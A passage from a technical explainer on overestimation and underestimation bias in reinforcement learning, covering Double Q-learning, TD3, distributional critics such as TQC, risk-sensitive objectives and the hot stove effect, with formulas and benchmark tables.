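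The bias affects only the move left, because going right ends the episode and its target is a real reward with no estimate in it. The same asymmetry arises whenever an agent can stop or continue, and maximization bias then favors continuing.

### When overestimation helps

If the average reward on the left is positive, the same overestimation helps, and Q-learning learned quickly in that case. Lan and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An agent that overestimates a good region visits it often enough to learn that it is good, whereas one that underestimates it may never find out. If the region is bad, overestimating it makes the agent spend too long there.

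Karimpanal and colleagues support this with a formula for how an estimate's error changes. Let $Q^*$ be the true value under the best policy, and let $t_j$ be the error in the target at update $j$. After $m$ more updates,

$$Q_{n+m} - Q^* = (1-\alpha)^m\,(Q_n - Q^*) + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-\alpha)^{i-1}\,t_{n+m-i}$$

The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the second is a weighted sum of the errors in the targets, with the most recent weighted most heavily. An estimate that starts at 0 is too low in a good region, so targets that are too high bring it to the right value sooner. In a bad region it starts too high, so targets that are too low have the same effect.

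Karimpanal and colleagues call the good regions "low risk" and the bad ones "high risk". These labels fit a problem in which only the average reward matters, but a region with a good average can still contain a rare, irreversible loss. Overestimation would draw an agent to such a region just as strongly, and could raise its score while causing more accidents.

### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

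Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed as a remedy, keeps two estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, for every action. After each move, the agent picks one of the two at random to update. If it picks $Q_1$, it finds the next action that $Q_1$ rates highest, but uses $Q_2$'s value for that action:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_2\!\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\right)$$

If it picks $Q_2$, the roles are reversed. Each experience trains only one of the estimates, so their errors are largely independent.

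A double estimator applies the second estimate from the previous section at every training step. The table shows its effect in the left-or-right problem, both for the losing region and for one with an average reward of +0.1. Each entry is the chance that left looks better than right. The agent with two estimates uses half its tries to choose an action and the other half to value it.

| Tries of each action | Losing region, one estimate | Losing region, two estimates | Good region, one estimate | Good region, two estimates |
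|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 35% | over 99% | 65% |
| 50 | 61% | 19% | over 99% | 81% |
| 100 | 29% | 11% | over 99% | 89% |
| 200 | 6% | 4% | over 99% | 96% |

The second estimate makes the agent much less likely to choose the losing region but more likely to miss the good one. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, Double Q-learning underestimated the good region so much that it learned a worse policy.

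Double Q-learning underestimates the next state's value when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and all estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. $Q_1$ picks the worse action 24% of the time, and $Q_2$ then gives that action's lower value, so the double estimate of the next state's value averages 0.76. A single estimator would average 1.20. The true value is 1, so the double estimate has a slightly larger bias in this example.

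The bias can be large in practice too. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's grid, Double Q-learning estimated the value of the starting state at about −7.58, when its true value was 0.36. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the true value at the start was about 181. A neural-network version of Q-learning overestimated it by 1,459, and a double version underestimated it by 132.

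Wagenbach and Sabatelli also saw underestimation change behavior. Their Double Q-learning agent earned less at blackjack because it stopped when it should have drawn another card. It probably did so because stopping leads to a real reward, while drawing often leads to another state whose value the agent underestimates. This bias towards stopping is the reverse of the bias towards continuing. It makes the agent more cautious if stopping is safe, as when it can decline a task. But if stopping is dangerous, as it may be for a vehicle in traffic, underestimation could lead the agent into danger.

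### Double DQN and what it leaves uncorrected

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate values. It learned to play Atari video games from screen images. To keep its targets steady, DQN computes them with a second network, the *target network*, a copy of the first that the agent updates only every 10,000 steps. DQN uses the target network both to choose the best next action and to estimate that action's value.

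Van Hasselt and colleagues modified DQN so that the current network picks the next action, while the target network still estimates its value. They compared this method, Double DQN, with the original on 49 games, scaling scores so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

| Test | DQN, median score | Double DQN, median score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starting positions | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Starting positions from a human expert's games | 47.5% | 88.4% |

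DQN overestimated in all 49 games, even though the games involved no randomness. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its estimates began to rise sharply, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. This is good evidence that the overestimates did harm in those two games. Double DQN's effect varied a lot between games, however. From the usual starting positions, it scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18. Switching to Double DQN raised the score from 70% to 180% in Asterix but lowered it from 63% to 21% in Centipede. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating.

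Double DQN's two networks are not independent, because one is an older copy of the other. They are identical just after each refresh, so the method briefly becomes ordinary Q-learning again. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore refreshed the target network only a third as often in a tuned version. This change and two others raised the median score to 116.7% in games begun from expert starting positions.

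Even the tuned version still overestimates. Nagarajan and colleagues tested a slightly modernized form of it on 57 games and found that it overestimated in all but one. Their method, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two sets of estimates on different batches of data and uses each set to evaluate the actions that look best under the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the games and scored higher in 47.

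They also varied how much of the neural network the two estimates share. The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of the results, so a few games with extreme scores can't dominate them.

| What the two estimates share | Estimation bias | Score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All layers except the last | Usually too high | 31% higher |
| Only the layers that process the image | Lower, often too low | 32% higher |
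| Nothing | Lowest, often too low | 23% higher |

Fully separate networks reduced overestimation the most but improved the scores the least. In a further test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each estimate its own store of past experience. This reduced overestimation further, but when the networks were separate too, the scores dropped substantially. Separating the estimates makes their errors more independent but leaves each with less to learn from. A method's score therefore doesn't show how much bias it removed.

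### Slower learning and false resting points

Double Q-learning uses each experience to update only one of its two estimates, so it learns more slowly at first if the step size stays the same. Weng and colleagues found that doubling the step size and averaging the two estimates solves this problem. They proved that the long-run squared error then equals that of ordinary Q-learning if both methods converge, there is a single best policy, and the values are a linear function of the state's features. In CartPole, Q-learning needed 645 episodes on average to learn a good policy, while Double Q-learning with both changes needed 488.

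Underestimation can also keep an agent from finding the best policy. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay and receive 1.1, or leave for the second and receive 1. In the second, it receives 1 at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Each update adds a random error of up to 1 in either direction.

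An agent that already values the first state at 110 keeps doing so, because the errors are far smaller than the gap of 10. But suppose it values the state at 100.16. Staying then looks as if it is worth $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100.16 = 100.26$, only 0.26 more than leaving. With errors of up to 1, the agent picks staying just 62% of the time, and the average value of its choices is

$$0.62 \times 100.26 + 0.38 \times 100 = 100.16$$

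This is the value it started with, so the estimate doesn't move on average. A third resting point lies at 101.16, where the agent stays 93% of the time. Ren and colleagues compare these false resting points to saddle points in optimization. Random errors may eventually push an agent out of them, but learning can slow down badly around them. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in clipped double Q-learning, a variant that takes the lower of two estimates. Whether ordinary Q-learning can have more than one resting point is an open question.

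At the lowest resting point, the agent takes the worse action 38% of the time without overestimating anything. If that action were hazardous, underestimation would cause the unsafe choices.

### Adjusting the bias

Maxmin Q-learning lets the designer choose the amount of bias. The agent keeps $N$ estimates for each action, takes the lowest one for each action, and then uses the highest of these minimums in its target. With Thrun and Schwartz's errors and $m$ equally good actions, Lan and colleagues show that the average bias is

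$$\gamma\epsilon\left(1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{k+1/N}\right)$$

When $N = 1$, this equals Q-learning's bias, and it falls towards $-\gamma\epsilon$ as $N$ grows. The table gives the bias as a multiple of $\gamma\epsilon$, assuming each estimate's errors stay the same size.

| Number of estimates | Two actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.78 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.13 |
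| 4 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

Using two estimates nearly removes the bias when there are two actions, but leaves half of it when there are eight. If some states have more good actions than others, an agent could therefore overestimate the value of some states and underestimate the value of others, whatever number of estimates $N$ the designer chose.

Maxmin Q-learning did as well as or better than the alternatives in Lan and colleagues' seven benchmark games. It also performed best with noisy rewards in Mountain Car, a task in which an agent has to drive a car to a goal in as few steps as possible. With extremely noisy rewards, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. In the two games where they compared different values of $N$, using more estimates slowed learning at first but led to better final scores. In other tests, a poor choice of $N$ did more harm. On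 a grid task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, Karimpanal and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.05 for Maxmin Q-learning, against 0.57 for Q-learning.

Their own method, balanced Q-learning, adjusts the bias during training. It mixes the highest and lowest estimates for the next state:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\left[\beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + (1-\beta)\min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

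The weight $\beta$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary Q-learning. It rises when an estimate is below its target and falls when the estimate is above it. In the left-or-right problem, balanced Q-learning also favored the losing side at first but corrected itself within a few hundred episodes. When the left side was good, it did about as well as Q-learning.

### Scores, average bias and accidents

Most of these experiments measure scores or average bias, and neither shows how often an agent has accidents. Nagarajan and colleagues average the bias over all the actions an agent takes during test episodes, so the result could be close to zero if the agent greatly overrated a few hazardous actions but slightly underrated many harmless ones.

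The Atari agents also trained on rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1. A loss of 1,000 points counted the same as a loss of one, so the agents couldn't learn that some losses were far worse than others.

Karimpanal and colleagues ran two tests that involve hazards. In Island Navigation, which other researchers designed to test safe exploration, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Balanced Q-learning had an average reward of 36.2, compared with 35.4 for Maxmin Q-learning, 32.9 for Double DQN and 30.4 for DQN. These averages are consistent with fewer accidents, but the paper does not report how often each agent entered the water.

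The other test was a cliff grid with a penalty of 100 for falling and 1 for any other move. Q-learning took the shortest route, right along the edge. Balanced Q-learning mostly kept away from the edge because its target includes the value of the worst next action, which beside the cliff is stepping off. Correcting overestimates doesn't explain this difference. Moves in this grid always have the same result, so the edge is the best route for an agent that never moves at random, and Q-learning would take it even with perfectly accurate estimates.

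## Overestimation in actor-critic methods and distributional critics

Q-learning compares the estimates for every action in a state to find the action with the highest one. A robot that can apply any torque to its joints can't compare every action, because it has infinitely many. *Actor-critic* methods instead use two neural networks. The *critic* estimates Q-values, and the *actor* outputs an action. Training shifts the actor's output in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. The actor therefore still drifts towards actions whose values the critic overestimates, even though no step takes a maximum over actions.

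### How the actor finds the critic's errors

Suppose the action is a single number $a$ with true value $-a^2$, so the best action is 0. The critic estimates this value as $-a^2 + ea$, where $e$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its error averages zero for any fixed action. But the actor maximizes the estimate, which peaks at $a = e/2$. The estimate there is 0.25 and the true value is −0.25, so the critic overestimates the value of the actor's choice by 0.5 for either value of $e$.

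The actor doesn't have to reach the top for this to happen. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, compare two small updates to the actor, one that climbs the critic's estimates and one that climbs the true values. Call the resulting policies $\pi_c$ and $\pi_t$. Write $J$ for a policy's true average value and $\hat{J}$ for the critic's estimate of it. Then

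$$\hat{J}(\pi_c) \;\geq\; \hat{J}(\pi_t) \;\geq\; J(\pi_t) \;\geq\; J(\pi_c)$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each small update increases the function it is meant to maximize at least as much as the other update does. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not underestimate the value of $\pi_t$ on average. If it holds, the critic's estimate for the policy the agent actually adopts is at least as high as that policy's true value.

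The excess from one update may be small, but the critic then trains on targets that include its own value estimate for the actor's next action. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this feedback on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates settled even when its target network changed quickly. When the actor kept learning from the critic, the same fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge.

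Double DQN's correction does little to reduce overestimation in actor-critic methods, because the actor changes so slowly that the current value network and its older copy give nearly the same estimates. Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics works better, but some overestimation remains because the critics learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates.

### Taking the lower of two critics

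Fujimoto and colleagues therefore proposed *clipped double Q-learning*, which trains two critics on a shared target containing the lower of their estimates:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

Here $a'$ is the actor's choice in the next state. The full algorithm, TD3, also updates the actor half as often as the critics, so that the critics' errors can shrink first. It adds a little random noise to $a'$, which averages the estimate over similar actions, so a narrow peak in the critic has less influence on the target.

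The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. If the critics estimate 10 and 14, the average is 12, the penalty is half the gap, or 2, and the target uses 10. Nauman and Cygan (2023) point out in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* that this penalty depends on how much the critics disagree, which roughly measures estimation error, not the spread of outcomes. Suppose two actions are equally good, but the critics' independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 for one action and 5 for the other. Taking the lower estimate puts the first action 0.56 below its true value on average and the second 2.8 below. This reverses the usual advantage of actions with noisy value estimates, and Fujimoto and colleagues expect it to make policy updates safer.

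The penalty disappears when the critics agree, even if both are wrong. Because they train on the same experience and targets, they could easily make the same mistake about a hazard the agent has rarely encountered.

The table shows what the lower-of-two rule contributed in four tasks that reward simulated robots for moving forward. Each score is the average return over ten runs of a million steps each. All the methods include TD3's other changes.

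| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the lower-of-two rule | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning with two actors | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN's correction | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Without the rule, TD3 lost about four fifths of its score on Ant and over 40% on Hopper and Walker2d, but it did slightly better on HalfCheetah. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only the rule to a simpler agent, its score rose from 564 to 3,819 on Ant but fell from 8,401 to 6,470 on HalfCheetah.

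The rule can push estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far less harmful than overestimation because, they argue, the actor avoids underrated actions, so the errors don't spread through the targets. This is a good argument about how errors accumulate, but it applies less well to safety. If the critics underrate a safe action, the actor will avoid it and take another action, which may be less safe.

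### Critics that predict a distribution

An ordinary critic outputs one number for each action, the average return. A *distributional critic* predicts how the returns are distributed. A common type outputs a fixed number of values called atoms, each estimating one quantile of the return. With 25 atoms, the lowest estimates the return that 2% of attempts fall below, the second estimates the return that 6% fall below, and so on up to 98%. The Q-value is the average of the atoms.

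Training sets the value of each atom using an asymmetric penalty. For the 98% atom, the penalty for a prediction that is too low is 49 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. The average penalty is therefore smallest when 98% of returns lie below the prediction.

A distributional critic can distinguish outcomes that an average would combine. In a toy problem from *DROP* (2024), where a point has to steer towards a goal, the critic predicted separate clusters of returns for penalties in an outer zone and for failure in an inner one. But the average of a predicted distribution can be too high for the same reasons as any other critic's estimate.

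Rare disasters are another source of optimism. Suppose an action returns 10 in 99% of attempts and −990 in the remaining 1%, so its true value is 0. A critic with 25 atoms estimates quantiles from 2% to 98%, all of which equal 10 here, so even a perfectly trained one would value the action at about 10. With 100 atoms, the lowest would be at the 0.5% quantile and would include the loss.

### Dropping the highest predictions

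*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) uses the atoms to correct overestimation more finely than taking the minimum across critics allows. Its method, *truncated quantile critics* (TQC), pools the atoms that several critics predict for the next state and action, drops the highest and trains every critic on the rest.

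Suppose two critics have five atoms each, and the method drops one atom per critic, or two in total. One critic predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which average 6. The other predicts 3, 5, 7, 19 and 21, which average 11. All ten atoms together average 8.5, and dropping the two highest, 19 and 21, lowers the average to 5.6. If the reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each remaining atom $z$ becomes a target $1 + 0.9z$, so the targets range from 2.8 to 10 and average 6.1. Both critics then adjust their five atoms to fit these eight targets.

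Both dropped atoms came from the critic with the higher predictions. If the method had removed the top atom from each critic, the atom at 19 would have stayed and the average would have been 6.75. Pooling thus limits the error when one critic overestimates far more than the others.

Kuznetsov and colleagues used five critics with 25 atoms each and usually dropped ten of the 125 atoms, or 8%. The actor is trained to maximize the average of all the atoms, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and dropping atoms again would correct for overestimation twice. The table compares TQC with TD3 and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which, like TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates and also rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied. Scores are average returns in thousands.

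| Task | TD3 | SAC | TQC | Atoms dropped per critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.31 | 2.86 | 3.71 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 15.12 | 12.41 | 18.09 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 5.11 | 5.76 | 7.03 | 2 |
| Ant | 5.68 | 6.16 | 8.01 | 2 |
| Humanoid | 5.40 | 7.76 | 9.54 | 2 |

TQC had the highest score in every task, but truncation doesn't explain all of the improvement. On HalfCheetah the best setting dropped nothing, so the whole gain there came from larger networks, more critics and distributional predictions. Tests on Walker2d and Humanoid added the changes one at a time, and distributional predictions and additional critics each raised the scores. Truncation also helped on these two tasks, where dropping two or three atoms per critic worked best. Using five critics made training on Walker2d take more than three times as long as with SAC.

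Kuznetsov and colleagues used separate trial runs to choose how many atoms to drop for each task. In *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) tested TQC without this tuning, dropping the same number of atoms (0, 2 or 5) on each of six tasks. Dropping none was substantially worse on three tasks and unstable on Ant. Dropping two was the best overall choice but clearly worse than their adaptive method on two tasks. Dropping five performed about as well as the adaptive method on only two tasks.

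### How truncation penalizes outcome spread

Truncation lowers the estimate when critics disagree, as in the example with two critics, but also when they all correctly predict a wide spread of outcomes. Suppose one action always pays 10 and another has normally distributed payouts with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. If the critics are perfectly accurate, dropping the top 8% of predicted payouts leaves the estimate for the first action at 10 and lowers the estimate for the second to 8.4. Since the critics made no error, this difference is entirely risk aversion.

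The effect grows with distance from the payout, because the method truncates again at each step back. Suppose a fixed sequence of moves leads to the random payout. One step earlier, the critics learn from the lowest 92% of outcomes. Two steps earlier, they learn from the lowest 92% of those, or 85% of the original outcomes. Ten steps earlier, only the lowest 43% are left, with an average of about 0.9 before discounting. At that distance, an actor with perfectly accurate critics would prefer a sure payout of 2 to a gamble worth 10 on average.

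Kuznetsov and colleagues present the penalty on variance as an advantage, since highly variable returns tend to increase overestimation. That is reasonable early in training, when an option with more variable outcomes usually also has a larger estimation error. But the penalty remains after more data has reduced the error.

TQC's risk aversion is also a poor fit for a designer who worries about accidents, because it would steer an agent away from long shots much more strongly than from rare disasters. For example, a gamble that pays 10 with probability 96% and −240 otherwise has the same mean (0) and variance as one that pays −10 with probability 96% and 240 otherwise. Dropping the top 8% of outcomes lowers the first gamble's mean only to −0.9, because it removes a few of the many ordinary payouts, but lowers the second's to −10, because it removes every win.

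### Critics that reward spread

A designer can also make a critic favor wide outcomes. The entropic risk measure that Marthe and colleagues maximized on their cliff grid, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta Z}]$ for a random return $Z$, can do this. If $Z$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{\beta Z}$ is $e^{\beta\mu + \beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\beta$ gives

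$$\mu + \frac{\beta}{2}\sigma^2$$

so a positive $\beta$ adds a bonus for variance and a negative one subtracts a penalty.

For example, suppose an agent can take a sure 10 or a gamble that pays 5 or 13 with equal probability. The gamble has a mean of 9 and a variance of 16, so the normal formula values it at $9 + 8\beta$, which is more than 10 when $\beta$ is above 0.125. The exact measure values the gamble above 10 when $\beta$ is above about 0.13. For larger $\beta$ the normal formula is misleading. At $\beta = 1$ it gives 17, more than the gamble can ever pay, while the exact value is 12.3.

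Nauman and Cygan apply the same exponential to disagreement between critics. They show that it approximately yields the critics' average plus a multiple of their variance, and conclude that TD3 and SAC behave like risk-averse agents with an exponential utility. The match is loose because the lower-of-two rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, not the variance. Still, their result shows that the same formula can express an attitude to chance or to ignorance, depending on what the designer substitutes for $Z$.

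Other risk-seeking objectives require changing the agent's state as well as the critic's formula. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* includes a risk-seeking counterpart to conditional value-at-risk, a common safety measure that averages the worst outcomes. The best action for these objectives can depend on what the agent has already earned. An agent whose only objective is to finish above 10 points might gamble if it has 2 and play safe if it has 9. The paper therefore adds a running total of past rewards, which it calls stock, to the state.

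### Optimism about one's own actions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that some optimistic value functions are exactly risk-seeking measures. They value a policy as if the agents could switch to better actions, minus a penalty for departing from what the policy would actually do. With a standard penalty, the value of a state becomes

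$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[e^{\beta Q(s,a)}\right]$$

This is the entropic measure, but the average runs over the agents' own actions. The value of an action still uses a plain average over what the environment might do next:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The agents are therefore optimistic about each other and neutral about luck.

This can help them cooperate. Suppose two agents earn 10 if they meet at one square, but an agent that goes there alone loses 10. Another square pays 5 whatever the partner does. If the partner comes to the meeting square 60% of the time, going there is worth only 2 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes the 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimistic value of going is 5.8, so the agent goes. If both agents reason this way, they soon meet there every time and earn 10. Optimism about a slippery ledge has no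 such effect, because the agent's optimism doesn't change how slippery the ledge is.

In a grid world with a similar trap, Zhang and colleagues found that risk-neutral agents mostly settled in the safer, worse position, while optimistic agents spent most of their time in the best one. The gain from optimism was small in a second task, where two agents tilt a table to keep a ball centered. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2 (standard deviation 1.6), compared with 167.1 (standard deviation 4.1) for ordinary decentralized Q-learning.

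The optimism also fades as the agents settle on fixed moves. When every agent always makes the same move in a given state, the optimistic value equals the ordinary one. However, the version that learns from samples assumes that each joint action always has the same result. In a random environment, its updates would also average the exponentials over lucky and unlucky transitions, which would make the agents risk-seeking about the environment's randomness too.

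### Exploration bonuses based on spread

Some agents become risk-seeking because their designers wanted them to explore. A neural network gives no direct measure of what the agent doesn't know, so some methods base the exploration bonus on the spread of a distributional critic's atoms. One of these, DLTV, picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average return} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}\;\sigma_+$$

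where $t$ counts time steps and $\sigma_+$ measures how far the upper half of the atoms lies above the median. The bonus shrinks with time, but $\sigma_+$ includes real outcome spread, which does not shrink.

In *Pitfall of Optimism*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) tested DLTV on a short chain of states with almost the same choice as before. Two moves left lead to a reward very close to 10, and two moves right lead to about 5 or 13 with equal probability. The agent should go left, but DLTV kept going right. It learned an accurate distribution for the right side and a poor one for the left, where it had too little experience. By the time it began to try other actions, its bonus had become too small for much exploration. At their setting of $c = 50$, the bonus would favor the right side for hundreds of thousands of steps even if every estimate were perfect.

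The agent's estimate for the right side had no error. ItFavored that side because the bonus counted known randomness as uncertainty that more experience could reduce. In this chain the mistake loses the agent one point per attempt, but if the wide option were hazardous, the bonus would keep leading the agent into danger long after it knew the odds.

Multiplying DLTV's bonus by a random number that averages zero largely fixed the problem. The agent then favors spread at some moments and avoids it at others, so it collects data on actions with both high and low spread. Cho and colleagues' own method, perturbed quantile regression, gives the atoms random weights when choosing the next action and makes the weights more equal over time. They prove that the average values still converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy.

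On 55 Atari games, the method averaged 1,121% of the human level, compared with 559% for the same kind of distributional agent with ordinary random exploration. The median rose only from 118% to 124%, so a few games with very high scores account for much of the difference in averages. The method scored higher than the ordinary agent in 39 of the 55 games.

### Tuning pessimism during training

Since no fixed amount of pessimism suits every task, several methods adjust it as the agent learns. Dorka and colleagues compare the critic's estimates with the returns the agent has recently received. Their method drops more of TQC's atoms when the estimates were too high and fewer when they were too low. It matched the performance of TQC with the best fixed setting for each task and had smaller errors in its value estimates. The number of dropped atoms differed greatly between tasks and often changed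 during training. The same approach improved TD3, where it adjusts the weight of the lower of the two critics' estimates in the target.

*Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar rule that depends only on whether the average error is positive or negative. Applied to TQC, the rule did about as well in a single run as the second-best of six settings tried in a search.

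Their results also include two clear failures. On Walker2d, a version of the rule for a TD3-like method brought the average bias closer to zero than several fixed settings did, but it scored considerably worse. The same happened with Maxmin Q-learning in the game Pixelcopter. They suggest that one correction for all states may be too inflexible. Also, if the agent rarely visits hazardous states, errors there will barely affect the average bias.

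Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, let the correction vary with the state. They mix the critic's estimate for the next action with a low estimate for the next state as a whole. A separate network learns this low estimate from the values of actions the agent has taken, using a loss that penalizes overestimates 99 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. Over five robot tasks, the change raised TD3's average score from 5,659 to 5,940 and TQC's from 6,030 to 6,461.

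Like balanced Q-learning, this method makes the agent tend to avoid places where a slip would greatly reduce its reward, even if the critic's value estimates there are accurate.

A single actor also has to both explore boldly and supply cautious training targets. Nauman and Cygan split these jobs between two actors. The optimistic actor only gathers experience, and it favors actions on which the critics' estimates differ. The pessimistic actor provides the training targets and the agent's final behavior. This improved scores and learning speed on a range of movement and manipulation tasks. The finished agent might be more cautious, but during training the optimistic actor deliberately steers it toward actions for which the critics' estimates are least reliable.

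Most of this evidence again consists of scores, but *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) measured failures directly. At every step, its agent sets its attitude to risk, meaning the spread of possible outcomes, according to how unfamiliar the state looks. The agent measures unfamiliarity by the error of a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the states it visits, since the error is larger in states unlike those. In several locomotion tasks, adapting to risk in this way cut failure rates by up to a factor of seven compared with agents that had a fixed attitude to risk or ignored it.

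*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) reports safety costs for agents in six Safety Gym environments, which measure unsafe behavior separately from reward. Giving more weight to the attempts that went badly reduced these costs and raised the total reward, even without a limit on cost. However, the agent has to experience some bad outcomes before it can learn from them.

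## When experience corrects optimism, and pessimism where it cannot

An agent that keeps learning while it acts corrects its overestimates faster than its underestimates. When it overrates a lever, it pulls that lever, and the payouts bring the estimate down. But it passes over a lever it underrates, so it gets no new data that could raise the estimate.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). A cat that burns itself on a stove will stay off it and never find out that the stove is usually cold. They argued that people and organizations can look risk-averse simply because they repeat what has worked, which biases them against risky and novel options. Learners that adapt slowly or imprecisely have less of this bias, but they also stay longer with options that really are poor.

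An agent can become too pessimistic about an option just by trying it less often after poor results. In Denrell (2024), *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average of those two payoffs is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After both rounds, the expected value of the learner's average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners have a negative average.

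The bias arises because the later trials dilute good first impressions more than bad ones. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more trials bring the expected average down to 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, a single further trial brings it up only to −2/3, or −0.67. With $k$ first trials, $h$ further trials after a good start and $l$ after a bad one, the expected error is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

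where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. An option with five times the outcome spread is therefore underrated five times as much. The sign flips if $l$ is larger than $h$, so an agent that looked more closely at options with bad first results would end up slightly optimistic.

Using a correct prior, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy, removes the bias on average but not for most learners. Denrell simulated learners whose options had true values averaging 0. Their final estimates also averaged 0, but 53% to 58% were negative, depending on the noise. The negative estimates were based on fewer trials, so they stayed closer to the prior mean. There were fewer positive estimates, but they were larger.

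The hot stove effect works against the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example with eight levers, an agent that had pulled each lever 25 times picked a wide one 91% of the time. If the agent keeps learning, its average for the overrated wide lever will probably fall until another lever looks better. The agent then stops pulling the wide lever, often with an estimate that is now too low.

### Why a simple learner avoids a fair gamble

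Haupt and Narayanan proved that this effect can reverse an agent's apparent taste for risk. They studied *epsilon-greedy* learning, in which the agent picks at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the option with the highest average payoff so far. When such an agent chooses between a sure 0 and an even gamble on 1 or −1, it eventually chooses the sure 0 with probability approaching 1, even though it was not designed to take risk into account.

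The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/t$ in round $t$ meets this requirement. One of the best options must have a guaranteed payoff, and every other option's payoffs must be symmetric around their average. In simulations, the agent also avoided gambles with asymmetric payoffs. When the payoff of the safest good option varied a little, the agent still favored that option, but not exclusively.

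The proof tracks the running total of the gamble's payouts, which is a random walk. While the total is above zero, the gamble looks better than the sure 0, so the agent pulls it in nearly every round and the total changes quickly. Once the total drops below zero, the agent pulls the gamble only when it explores, so the total can stay negative for a very long time. The chance that such a walk stays above zero for $n$ steps is about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or 6% for 100 steps.

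A rough calculation with a constant $\varepsilon$ shows how strong the effect is. The agent pulls the gamble with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$ when the total is positive and $\varepsilon/2$ when it is negative. The total's typical distance from zero is proportional to the square root of these rates. Since the gamble is fair, the total must average zero, so if $p$ is the long-run chance that it is positive,

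$$p\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2} = (1-p)\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

With 10% exploration, $p$ is 19%, and the agent chooses the gamble 22% of the time, counting exploratory pulls. With 1% exploration it chooses the gamble 7% of the time, and with 0.1% only 2%.

The agent can also reject gambles that are better on average than the sure option. In one simulation, the gamble's payoff was drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.2, for an average of 0.1, while the sure option paid 0. The agent favored the sure option for a long time, though it should eventually learn to prefer the gamble.

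Deliberate optimism removes the bias. Haupt and Narayanan add a bonus to each option's average:

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the option. If the agent drops an option after a bad start, the option's bonus grows over time until the agent tries it again. If $\rho$ is large enough, the agent chooses equally good options equally often. With $\rho = 0.02$, the bonus was too small and the agent remained risk-averse. DLTV's bonus instead grows with the spread of an option's outcomes, which is why it made an agent seek risk.

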